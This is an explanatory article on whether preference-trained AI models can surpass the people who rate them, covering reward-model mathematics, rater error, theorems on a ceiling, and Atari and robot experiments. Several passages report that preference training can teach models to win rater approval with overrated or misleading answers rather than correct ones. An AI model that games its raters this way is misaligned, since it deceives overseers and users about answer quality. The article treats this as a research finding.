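# Do preference-trained AI models exceed the competence of the people who rate them?

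## What would it mean for a model to exceed its raters?

Preference training improves an AI model using people's judgments of its outputs. These people, called raters here and also labelers or annotators in technical papers, compare two or more outputs and mark the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones. Preference training normally comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic described pretraining its Claude Opus 5 model on internet text, other datasets and text from other models, then training it further. It also said that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection".

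"Better than the raters" can mean several things, and a model may be better in one sense but not in another. Some hold that a model cannot end up better than the raters who steer its training.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained models to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using a method that developers later applied to language models. A person watches two short video clips of the model's behavior and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the first model trains to earn high scores. These steps run at the same time, so the person compares new clips as the model's behavior improves. With a chatbot, people compare two written answers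 to the same prompt instead of clips.

A comparison carries no number, and the reward model has to supply one. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For two outputs A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and P is the predicted probability that a rater picks A. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and P is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because P depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

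Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores so that the choices raters made come out as probable. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so less probable choices change the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people occasionally make mistakes however obvious the choice. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

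The resulting score is only a proxy for quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". The comparisons usually come from many people. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling them produces a single score that depends on who compared what and how the fitting procedure combined their answers, rather than recovering a neutral human preference. The raters whom a model might exceed are therefore a pool, and the reward model need not agree with any one member of it.

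In the last step the model trains against the reward model, usually with a brake. As *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) states the objective, training seeks the largest value of

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The symbol π stands for the model in training, or more exactly for the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and π_ref stands for the model as it was before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities has moved from the second, and it is zero when they are identical. The positive number β sets the price of moving. Without that price the model could drift toward odd outputs unlike anything the raters compared, where the reward model's scores mean little.

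The exact solution to this objective is to multiply the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one 99% of the time, and the good answer scores 3 points higher. The good answer's probability rises to about 17% with β at 1, and to about 80% with β at 0.5. Preference training can therefore make a rare good answer common. In practice, it can't do this for an answer so improbable that the starting model never produces it, because neither the raters nor the reward model ever score that answer.

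Direct preference optimization, a variant of preference training, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026). In another variant, an AI model does the rating. Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) cites an experiment in which people preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 79% of the time when it was trained on AI ratings and 80% of the time when it was trained on human ratings.

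### Producing and judging

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the rater's choices, not how well the rater could do the task. This makes it necessary to distinguish two abilities that people often lump together as "competence." Producing competence is how well a rater does the task unaided, measured by giving the rater the task. Judging competence is how often the rater picks the better of two outputs, measured on pairs where the right choice is already known, with 50% being the score expected from flipping a coin.

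Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can "recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it", such as steering a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. Cunningham compares the gap between recognizing and demonstrating to one in memory, where people are much better at recognizing a word they have seen than at recalling it. He allows that in some domains what people produce and what they approve may coincide, in which case the distinction would make no difference.

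Saying that a model exceeds its raters could mean that it writes better summaries than they would, or that it picks the better of two summaries more often than they do. The first can be true without the second, just as a chef can cook better than a restaurant critic but be a worse judge of food.

How well a rater judges also depends on the conditions. The contractors in the 2017 experiments watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over the average comparison, which may be enough to judge a walking robot. A rater with three minutes to judge a long answer about whether two drugs are safe together can tell whether the answer is clear and whether it contradicts itself, but she can hardly check it. With an afternoon, reference works and a pharmacist to call, she would catch many more errors. A model might outperform the rater with three minutes but not the one with an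 afternoon, and an experiment with hurried raters cannot show whether the model would still outperform them if they had more time.

Tools can let people judge work that they could not read in full. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Nobody could have read it all, but by the next day a group of people had judged it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written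 checkers accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own check on university servers covered all 175,187 files and found no errors. He ran it with Claude Code, an AI system from the same company whose model had helped to find the proof, but the verdict rests on the checking programs, which anyone can run again.

The people who certified this proof needed far less competence than it would take to find it. Mathematics is an extreme case, though, because no program can certify an essay or a piece of medical advice in this way. The rater's time and knowledge matter much more in those cases.

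### Better than which person?

Even with the ability and the conditions fixed, "the raters" could mean a typical rater, the group's pooled opinion, or the best rater. Cunningham distinguishes four standards, which he calls weak, medium, strong and super-strong. Each compares squared errors (the distance between an answer and the truth, multiplied by itself), averaged over a set of questions.

Suppose three people guess the weights of two crates that weigh 100 and 200 kilograms. Ana guesses 101 and 193, Ben guesses 108 and 202, and Cem guesses 97 and 211. Ana's squared errors are 1 and 49, which average 25. Ben's average is 34 and Cem's is 65. The mean of the three guesses is 102 for the first crate and 202 for the second. It is off by 2 each time, so its average squared error is 4. The last column of the table shows the results if all three had guessed 10 kilograms higher on both crates.

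| Standard | What the model has to match or beat | Error | Error if all guess 10 kg higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the three people's errors | 41.3 | 181.3 |
| Medium | the error of their averaged answer | 4 | 144 |
| Strong | the error of the best person (Ana) | 25 | 65 |
| Super-strong | the best person on each question | 2.5 | 29 |

A model that guessed 103 and 203 would have an error of 9. Compared with the original guesses, that error is smaller than the typical person's and Ana's, but larger than that of the plain average of the three.

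Cunningham points out that neither the medium nor the strong standard is always the harder one to meet, and the two columns show why. In the original guesses, some people guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes mostly cancel and the average is far more accurate than Ana's guess. Such mistakes, which vary from rater to rater or from one occasion to the next, are random errors. The extra 10 kilograms is a shared error, a mistake that most people make in the same direction. Averaging doesn't remove it, so Ana alone then does better than the group.

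Cunningham thinks a model that learns from people can easily meet the weak, medium and strong standards by averaging out noise and combining the knowledge of different specialists. To meet the super-strong standard, the model has to be at least as good as the best person on each question. He thinks that would take something like joining facts that no single person held together, starting from better assumptions than people do, or drawing on knowledge that people can use to judge answers but not to produce them. He considers training on human evaluations an example of the last.

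His standards assume that every question has a true numerical answer. Studies of writing or advice seldom have one and usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred the model's output to a person's. A win rate above 50% against a mixed set of human texts comes closest to the weak standard, but it does not show that the model beats the best of the human writers.

### How the evidence can mislead

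A high win rate often comes from comparing the model with people who were not its raters. Cunningham gives the example of a well-known experiment on summarizing text, in which people preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The raters worked from explicit rubrics, but as far as he could tell, the people who wrote the comparison summaries had no particular incentive to satisfy those rubrics, so they may have been attempting a somewhat different task. The result shows that the model's summaries beat theirs by the raters' criteria. Testing whether the model beat the raters would require the raters to write their own summaries to the same rubrics.

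The measure itself can be the raters' opinion. If the "correct" label for a photograph or a social media post is whatever most human labelers said, then a model that disagrees with the majority loses a point even when the majority is wrong, and no model can score higher than perfect agreement. Cunningham's complaint in 2023 was that many benchmarks worked like this, so that nobody would notice when machines pulled ahead. Opinion as a measure can flatter a model too. Training raises the score that predicts raters' approval, and if approval is also the final test, a model that has become more pleasing looks the same as one that has become more accurate. The way out is ground truth, a measure that does not depend on what the raters think. For image recognition Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of known objects, or blurring old ones, so that the experimenter knows what is in the picture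 whatever a viewer sees. (For some questions there is no way out. If a sentence means what ordinary readers take it to mean, nobody can outdo ordinary readers as a group.)

A model that exceeds its raters may have gained its skill from a part of training that didn't involve them. It may have learned during pretraining from the writing of specialists who were not raters, or later from automatically checked rewards, where a program runs the model's code against tests or checks its final answer. Chess and Go programs that learned by playing against themselves are an older example of training with such rewards. They beat every human player, but they learned from the results of their games, so their success is not evidence about the limits of learning from raters.

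The most striking examples are the mathematical proofs of 2026. One was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years, and the checks leave no reasonable doubt that it is correct. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a longstanding conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked the argument. Models can do work beyond the reach of most experts, let alone most crowd workers, but this doesn't establish that preference training can take a model past the level of its raters.

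These results do not show how much preference training contributed. OpenAI attributes its result to a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one trained specifically for mathematics. That rules out specialized training as the explanation, but it does not separate the effects of pretraining, raters' comparisons and automatic checks. The Lean certificate establishes that a theorem is true, regardless of how Claude was trained. Anthropic's description of how it made Claude Opus 5, a related model, lists the stages but not what each contributes.

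Human guidance also makes it harder to judge how much of the Riemann proof to credit to the model. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting that contrasts an earlier batch of OpenAI results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert-guided work using Claude. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, did not know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but guessed that both contributed.

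A cleaner test would take a single model, train it further using only raters' comparisons, and compare its performance with that of the same raters on a task with known correct answers.

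## Why might the raters' competence be a ceiling?

According to the ceiling argument, a preference-trained model cannot become more competent than its raters. The argument rests on the plausible idea that if people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, their choices can't teach a model the difference. Some prominent researchers have made similar claims. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call training on human feedback "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that having people judge actions before seeing their consequences usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. By contrast, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) has a section titled "Human performance on a task isn't an upper bound ...".

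These statements conflict less than they seem to, because McAleese and colleagues are writing about people's ability to judge outputs. They note that people usually find it faster and easier to evaluate an output than to demonstrate an ideal one, so a limit set by raters' judgment could be well above anything they could write themselves.

The case for a ceiling consists of three arguments, based on imitation, information and optimization. The strength of each depends mostly on what kinds of mistakes the raters make.

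### Two ways to be right 70% of the time

Suppose each rater picks the better of two outputs 70% of the time. If their errors are random, each rater has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, and the majority will almost always be right once enough people rate the same pair. But if every rater is wrong on the same 30 pairs out of 100, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more confident, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time, however many raters there are.

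For numerical judgments, like the crate weights in the previous section, the difference fits in a short formula. If each person's error is a shared part b plus an independent random part with average square σ², then the mean of n people's answers has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

If people share a bias b of 10 and their independent errors have a standard deviation σ of 6, one person's expected squared error is 136. Averaging nine people's answers lowers it to 104, but averaging more answers can't bring it below 100, the square of the shared bias.

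If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are random, a reward model trained on enough of their comparisons can approach 100% accuracy. But when the raters all make the same errors, a reward model that predicts them perfectly is right only 70% of the time. Real raters make both kinds of error. The proportion of each can't be determined from the 70% figure alone, and measuring it requires several raters per pair and a known right answer.

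### Copying people

In the imitation version of the argument, a model trained to copy people can't be much better than the people it copies. This is a theorem in one simple case. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that learns, from unlimited data, to reproduce the choices of several experts in equal shares. If a third of the experts find the winning move in some chess position and the rest all make the same blunder, the model plays the winning move a third of the time. Its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's.

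The proof fails if the model always gives its most probable answer instead of sampling from all its possible answers, because this amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on records of online chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to less variation in the stronger players' moves, which left fewer stray mistakes to cancel. Voting does not correct shared errors, and in the blunder example it makes matters worse, since the model would now blunder every time.

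In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger version of the same effect in a simulation. They generated text from 100 artificial experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts about an invented world and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on this text got more than 80% of the facts right. But the experts' false beliefs were independent by design, and they note that real nonexperts often have the same misconceptions as each other.

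Even for pure copying, the ceiling holds only under certain conditions. It also doesn't carry over directly to preference training, where the raters don't supply the outputs. The solution in the previous section multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), and it doesn't include what the raters would have written. A rater whose own sonnets deserve 3 out of 10 might compare two sonnets from the model that deserve 5 and 8. If she can tell which is better, training moves the model toward writing sonnets like the one that deserves 8.

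*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it built a family of chat models, draws this contrast from experience. A model trained on written examples is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". When people compare the model's answers instead, they can give useful feedback even on writing that the best annotators would not produce. *Llama 2* also conjectures that preference training is responsible for the superior writing of language models in general.

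### What the raters never notice

Suppose two medical answers differ only in the dose of one drug, and no rater notices the difference. The raters then choose between the answers at random, and even a million such choices give no evidence about which dose is right. The information version of the argument generalizes from cases like this to claim that a model cannot learn anything its raters never notice.

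Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, puts this in mathematical form. Write Y* for the true answer, S for the signal that a rater gives, and Θ for the trained model. If the truth can affect the model only by way of the signal, the three form a chain, Y* → S → Θ, and a standard result called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(Y*; Θ) ≤ I(Y*; S)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, processing a signal cannot add information about the truth that the signal lacked, just as photocopying a blurred number plate cannot make it legible. A question with two equally likely answers carries 1 bit of uncertainty. One verdict from a rater who is right 70% of the time supplies about 0.12 bits, and no processing can extract more from that verdict.

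The inequality is correct, but Rodriguez Dominguez derives a minimum error from it (his Theorem 4) using a chain that omits the model's access to the question. In his own setup, the model sees the question X as well as the rater's signal, and the truth is a function of that question, Y* = f*(X).

Suppose raters mark sums as right or wrong and make random errors 30% of the time. Each verdict supplies 0.12 bits, and the theorem then implies that the model's error rate is at least 30%, the same as the raters'. But a model trained on many thousands of sums with these verdicts can learn how addition works, because the random errors cancel across examples, and can then mark every sum correctly. The theorem assumes that one rater's verdict is the only evidence about each answer, but the verdicts on all the other sums are evidence too.

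A sound version of the argument would replace the single answer with the whole rule f* and say that a model can't learn what all of its training data together leave undetermined. But this doesn't limit the model to the raters' level. Rodriguez Dominguez counts human-written text as part of human supervision, so a language model's training data include its pretraining text. Suppose a model has learned both what pharmacology textbooks say and what people repeat on internet forums. Raters who know little pharmacology might still notice often enough that the textbook-style answers are better. In principle, one bit of information is enough to choose between the two sources, and that choice determines thousands of answers that the raters could not have given.

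Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, treats the unnoticed difference with more care. In his model,

log odds of preferring A to B = η + β × (quality of A − quality of B)

where the log odds are the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B. The number β measures how much attention the quality difference gets (it is unrelated to the β in the training objective), and η is a habit that has nothing to do with quality, such as favoring a familiar format. With β at zero, comparisons carry no information about quality, however many there are. When β is small, learning is slow. Take a pair where attentive raters pick the better answer 73% of the time. By Xing's bound, finding out which answer is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 4 comparisons. With a tenth of the attention the raters pick the better answer 52.5% of the time, and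 it takes at least 325.

Raters' habits are another source of shared error. If raters consistently favor a familiar format, the reward model learns to treat that format as a sign of quality, and more comparisons only reinforce the mistake.

Xing also shows that a reward model can do worse than the majority of its raters. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C stands out next to B. The majority is right about each pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B's one lopsided win outweighs A's two narrow ones. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In about 15,000 real votes comparing chatbots, Xing found inconsistencies beyond what chance would produce, but they were small, and he notes that mixing different voters and prompts could also have caused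 them.

Collecting more labels also can't remove the error from an ambiguous instruction if the labels would look the same under either reading. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) considers an instruction to mark comments as toxic or safe that doesn't mention sarcasm. It could mean that sarcastic attacks are toxic, or that only literal insults are. Suppose these readings disagree on 10% of comments and the labels don't reveal which one the designer meant. Then no learner can guarantee an error below 5%, because whatever it does on the disputed comments, it will be wrong on at least half of them under one of the readings. The labels can be accurate on average and still not show how to classify the disputed comments. Anahtarci studies a language model's labels and says that applying his guarantee to human readings needs outside evidence, though the reasoning doesn't depend on who does the labeling.

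*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models the person giving feedback as a channel of limited capacity. If someone wants one of 1,024 equally likely things, it takes 10 bits to specify which. If the feedback conveys at most 4 bits, Cao's bound implies that any system will get it wrong at least half the time, however many training examples it has. The proof assumes the target is drawn at random, independently of the context, so nothing the model learned elsewhere could help it guess. This assumption fits a person with arbitrary private wishes better than it fits medicine or programming, where a model can know a great deal before anyone rates it.

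### The 2026 theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez's main result, which he calls the Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem, is more general than his information argument. Let R_H be a model's average loss when the raters' signals count as correct, and R* its average loss measured against the truth. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. All information about the truth that is available in training comes through the human signals.
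2. With enough data, training finds a model that makes R_H as small as possible.
3. Every model that makes R_H as small as possible has a true loss R* at least γ above the lowest achievable, where γ is greater than zero.

The conclusion is that the trained model's true loss stays at least γ above the lowest achievable, however much data it gets.

Assumption 3 is nearly the same as the conclusion. Under this assumption, whatever best fits the raters is wrong by at least γ, and the theorem concludes that a model which learns to fit the raters will therefore be wrong by at least γ. The proof never uses assumption 1, so the theorem doesn't show that a lack of information causes the gap. The version based on PAC-Bayes bounds, another tool from learning theory, also assumes such a gap outright. His causal version is more substantial. If two different truths would lead raters to give the same signals,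 no learner can use those signals to tell which one holds.

Shared errors can make assumption 3 true, but purely random errors don't, at least in the standard case where the loss is squared error and the errors average out to zero. In that case, random errors add the same constant to every model's R_H, so they don't change which model is best. Rodriguez Dominguez lists annotation noise as one of three sources of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the loss of meaning in language, but under his definition that noise contributes nothing once there is enough data.

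Even when all three assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that there is a gap between the model and the optimum. The raters' own performance is not part of the theorem. Suppose the raters answer 70% of questions correctly, the trained model 90%, and a perfect model 100%. The theorem holds with a gap of 10 percentage points, and the model still scores 20 points higher than its raters.

The experiments don't resolve this problem. For the tests on real preferences, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models, mostly on 1,000 comparisons and in one series on 2,000 to 16,000, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Mixing in scores from a small language model raised accuracy by 0.7 to 5.9 percentage points over human comparisons alone. But every accuracy in these tests is below 50%, worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the setup more than a limit on human feedback.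 There is also no clear plateau, since the largest model, trained on human comparisons alone, improved from 34.9% to 45.7% as the data grew. At 8,000 comparisons, all three models did slightly better without the added scores.

In a test on school mathematics, human-only scoring picked the correct one of two solutions 69.6% of the time. Scoring by the answer key picked it 100% of the time, but it could hardly have scored lower, since the answer key defines which solution is correct. Rodriguez Dominguez did not train a chatbot against any of these reward models or measure the raters' own accuracy, so his results can't show how a preference-trained model's competence compares with its raters'.

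### The answer that looks best

The optimization version applies even when no information is missing. Training pushes a model toward the outputs that raters score highest, which may not be the best ones. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, raises the worry that, with very large models, labelers may give low ratings to correct or insightful answers they can't fully understand, which would discourage the model from giving such answers. Silver and Sutton's ceiling likewise concerns strategies that a rater underappreciates. It doesn't cover a strategy that the rater would never have thought of but recognizes as good on seeing it.

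Rodriguez Dominguez tries to prove that some loss is inevitable here (his Theorem 7). He writes the raters' score for a way of behaving, π, as its true quality plus a bias:

U_H(π) = U*(π) + B(π)

He then claims that if the bias is not the same for every π, the highest-scoring behavior must be worse than the truly best one. This is false as stated. If the bias is half the true quality, three answers with qualities of 2, 4 and 6 get scores of 3, 6 and 9. The bias varies from answer to answer, but the best answer still wins. Any varying bias too small to change the winner is also a counterexample. The error in the proof is the use of "symmetry" to conclude that the two winners have equal bias, when the scores give an inequality in only one direction.

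That inequality is useful all the same. The behavior that wins on score, π_H, scores at least as high as the truly best one, π*, and rearranging gives

U*(π*) − U*(π_H) ≤ B(π_H) − B(π*)

The quality lost by training on scores is at most how much more the raters overrate the winning answer than the best one. Suppose a plain, correct answer has a quality of 8 and gets a score of 7, while a showy one has a quality of 5 and gets a 9. The raters underrate the plain answer by 1 and overrate the showy one by 4, so the loss can be at most 5. Training picks the showy answer and loses 3. If the raters' own answers have a quality of 4, the model still beats them. If the showy answer had a quality of 2 and the same score, the model would end up worse than its raters. The optimization argument therefore allows a model to be either better or worse than its raters.

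Errors that raters share are the lasting problem, because training pushes the model toward whatever raters consistently overrate. McAleese and colleagues warn that strongly optimizing against systematic flaws in human evaluation could lead to dangerous behavior, and Cao expects that once the useful signal runs out, further optimization will mostly fit quirks of the feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* supports this worry with experiments in which preference training raised human approval but not necessarily correctness. Random errors can also mislead when comparisons are few, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, but more comparisons reduce that problem.

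How much raters overrate a bad answer depends on what they can see when they judge it. Silver and Sutton say the ceiling doesn't apply when people report an answer's consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake knows something that an expert who has only read the recipe doesn't, so her verdict can teach a model to write better recipes than the expert would have predicted.

Whether the raters' competence is a ceiling also depends on how hard the outputs are to judge, which changes as models improve. Leike (2024), one of the researchers behind the 2017 method, said in a July talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that he had "some amount of evidence" that the method will not scale. The evidence came from experiments in which small models stood in for human raters. He also said that people hired to read chatbot answers could usually tell whether they were good, and that evaluating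 is easier than generating. Models have improved a great deal since then, and presumably more of their work is now work that a hired rater could not have produced and may struggle to check.

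## Can people train a skill they do not have?

People can clearly train some skills they do not have. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips by comparing pairs of short video clips. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Probably none of the researchers could have steered the robot through a backflip by hand, which would mean choosing the force at each joint many times a second, but they could see which of two attempts came closer.

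Judging is often easier than doing because it skips the hardest part of the work. Solving a Sudoku may require trying many combinations of digits, while checking a finished grid only requires looking over nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses Sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and adds that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to code, though anyone can quickly find out whether it works. With physical skills, the hard part is usually carrying out the movement, which a spectator doesn't have to do. Comparing is also easier than grading. Christiano and colleagues found that people could be consistent much more easily when comparing two clips than when scoring each one.

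### How much a judge can add

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that measures how much a judge's choices can improve a model, the generation-verification gap. They devised it to study language models that judge their own answers, but the definition works equally well with a person as the judge:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

- f is the generator, the model that produces answers. For each prompt x, it gives every possible answer y a probability.
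- J(f) is the average true quality of the generator's answers over all the prompts in a task. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J is the share of right answers.
- g is the judge, and û_g is the score that the judge gives to an answer.
- w is a rule that turns each score into a weight of zero or more.
- f[w(û_g)] is the reweighted generator. To get it, multiply the probability of each answer by its weight, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

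The gap is therefore the quality of the answers after the judge has selected among them, minus their quality before. The simplest rule keeps answers that score above a threshold (weight 1) and discards the rest (weight 0). With the rule w = exp(score/β), the reweighted generator exactly solves the preference-training objective given earlier.

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly. A judge, who may be unable to answer any of the questions herself, accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 20 are right and 80 are wrong, and she accepts 16 of each. Half of the accepted answers are right, compared with 20% of all answers, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

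If the model learns to match the accepted answers, it will be right 50% of the time. Suppose she then judges 100 new answers, and her errors are independent between rounds, so a wrong answer she accepted before has the same 20% chance of being accepted again. She accepts 40 of the 50 right answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right. A third round raises this to about 94%. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by four, because she is four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

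But suppose her verdict on any given answer never changes. In the second round she accepts every answer she accepted in the first, including the wrong ones she mistook for right. Further rounds therefore remove nothing, and the model stays at 50%. A second judge could remove some of the remaining wrong answers only if she didn't mistake all the same ones for right.

The ratio between the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers matters more than how many right answers she accepts. A strict judge who accepts 50% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would raise the same model from 20% to 71% correct in one round, though she would discard 86% of its answers. A judge who can barely tell right from wrong answers, and accepts 60% of right ones and 50% of wrong ones, would raise it to only 23%. If she slightly preferred wrong answers, accepting 60% of them and 50% of right ones, the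 model would drop to 17%.

It follows from the definition that, for any one prompt,

gap = covariance of weight and true quality / average weight

The covariance is positive when better answers tend to get larger weights. In the first example, the covariance is 0.096 and the average weight is 0.32, so their ratio is again 0.3. Song and colleagues point out that the gap must be positive if weight and quality are positively correlated on every prompt. The judge can make many mistakes, as long as her choices tend to favor the better answers.

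A positive gap also requires the generator's answers to differ in quality, because no judge can help by choosing among identical answers. Training must then teach the model to reproduce the selected answers, and the model improves less if it learns this only partly. The gap is not always positive in practice, since small language models mostly gained nothing from judging their own answers to mathematics problems.

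### What the contractors taught in 2017

Christiano and colleagues rated the backflip clips themselves, but in most of the other experiments they used contractors who didn't know the algorithm or the simulated robots. They gave the contractors one or two sentences about each task and advised them to pick the clip "in which better things happen". In Enduro, a driving game, "better" meant passing as many cars as possible and not letting other cars pass. The researchers also told the contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before they started. The contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task. The researchers blacked out the score so that the model could learn what counted as good play only from the comparisons.

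"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" measured the effect of human error by repeating its experiments with a synthetic judge, a program that always picks the clip with more reward under the task's own scoring rule. On the simulated robots, 700 human comparisons trained the models about as well as 350 to 700 synthetic ones, depending on the task. With 700 synthetic comparisons, the models nearly matched models trained directly on the scoring rule. With 1,400, they did slightly better.

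People sometimes did better than the program. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the task's own rule. In the driving game Enduro, training on human comparisons even beat training on the game's own score. A model that drives at random hardly ever passes another car, so it has little chance to learn how. The contractors tended to favor any progress toward passing, so the model could learn from partial progress. This result depends on the learning algorithm, though. A different algorithm, DQN, did about as well when trained on the game's own score as the contractors' model did.

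In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and changes the color of its blocks, the model trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the short clips may have been confusing and hard to evaluate. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so luck may have affected the results for individual games.

The backflip was one of three behaviors for which no scoring rule existed. The others were a two-legged robot running on one leg and a car in Enduro staying level with the cars around it. People could judge these behaviors only by watching the videos. Nobody recorded how well the contractors played the Atari games, so we can't know from the 2017 experiments whether the models played better than their raters.

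### Better than a game tester

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained models on nine games and had a human player to compare them with. The models first learned to copy an expert game tester's recorded play, then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds.

In most of these experiments, the judge was again a program with access to the game's score. The table shows results from runs with the program as judge, alongside the tester's average score and the scores of models that copied the same recordings but then trained on the game's score.

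| Game | Game tester | Trained on synthetic comparisons | Trained on the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

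Ibarz and colleagues describe the models' play as superhuman in two games, Pong and Enduro. The comparison is with one tester, who lost at Pong by an average of 8 points. Breakout looks like a third case on these figures, but they don't claim it. In the other six games the tester scored higher, often by a wide margin. In Enduro, copying the tester's mediocre driving even held the model back. Models that never saw that driving scored 1,600 with the same number of comparisons.

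The synthetic judge never mistakes the lower-scoring clip for the better one, so its success is weak evidence about human raters. Ibarz and colleagues ran separate experiments with contractors who had no experience of this kind of machine learning. The contractors' comparisons worked about as well as the synthetic ones in most games, better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The evidence for superhuman play in Pong therefore comes mainly from training with the synthetic judge.

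Enduro is stronger evidence. Ibarz and colleagues report that it was the only game in which the trained models were superhuman under all conditions, which should include the runs with human raters. The comparison was with an expert game tester who was not one of the raters, and the raters' own scores are again missing. But contractors hired to compare clips presumably didn't play better than the tester, so a model that beat the tester probably beat them too.

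The contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. To test the effect of random errors at this rate, Ibarz and colleagues added them to the synthetic judge's labels. The errors made little difference in most games but did considerable damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

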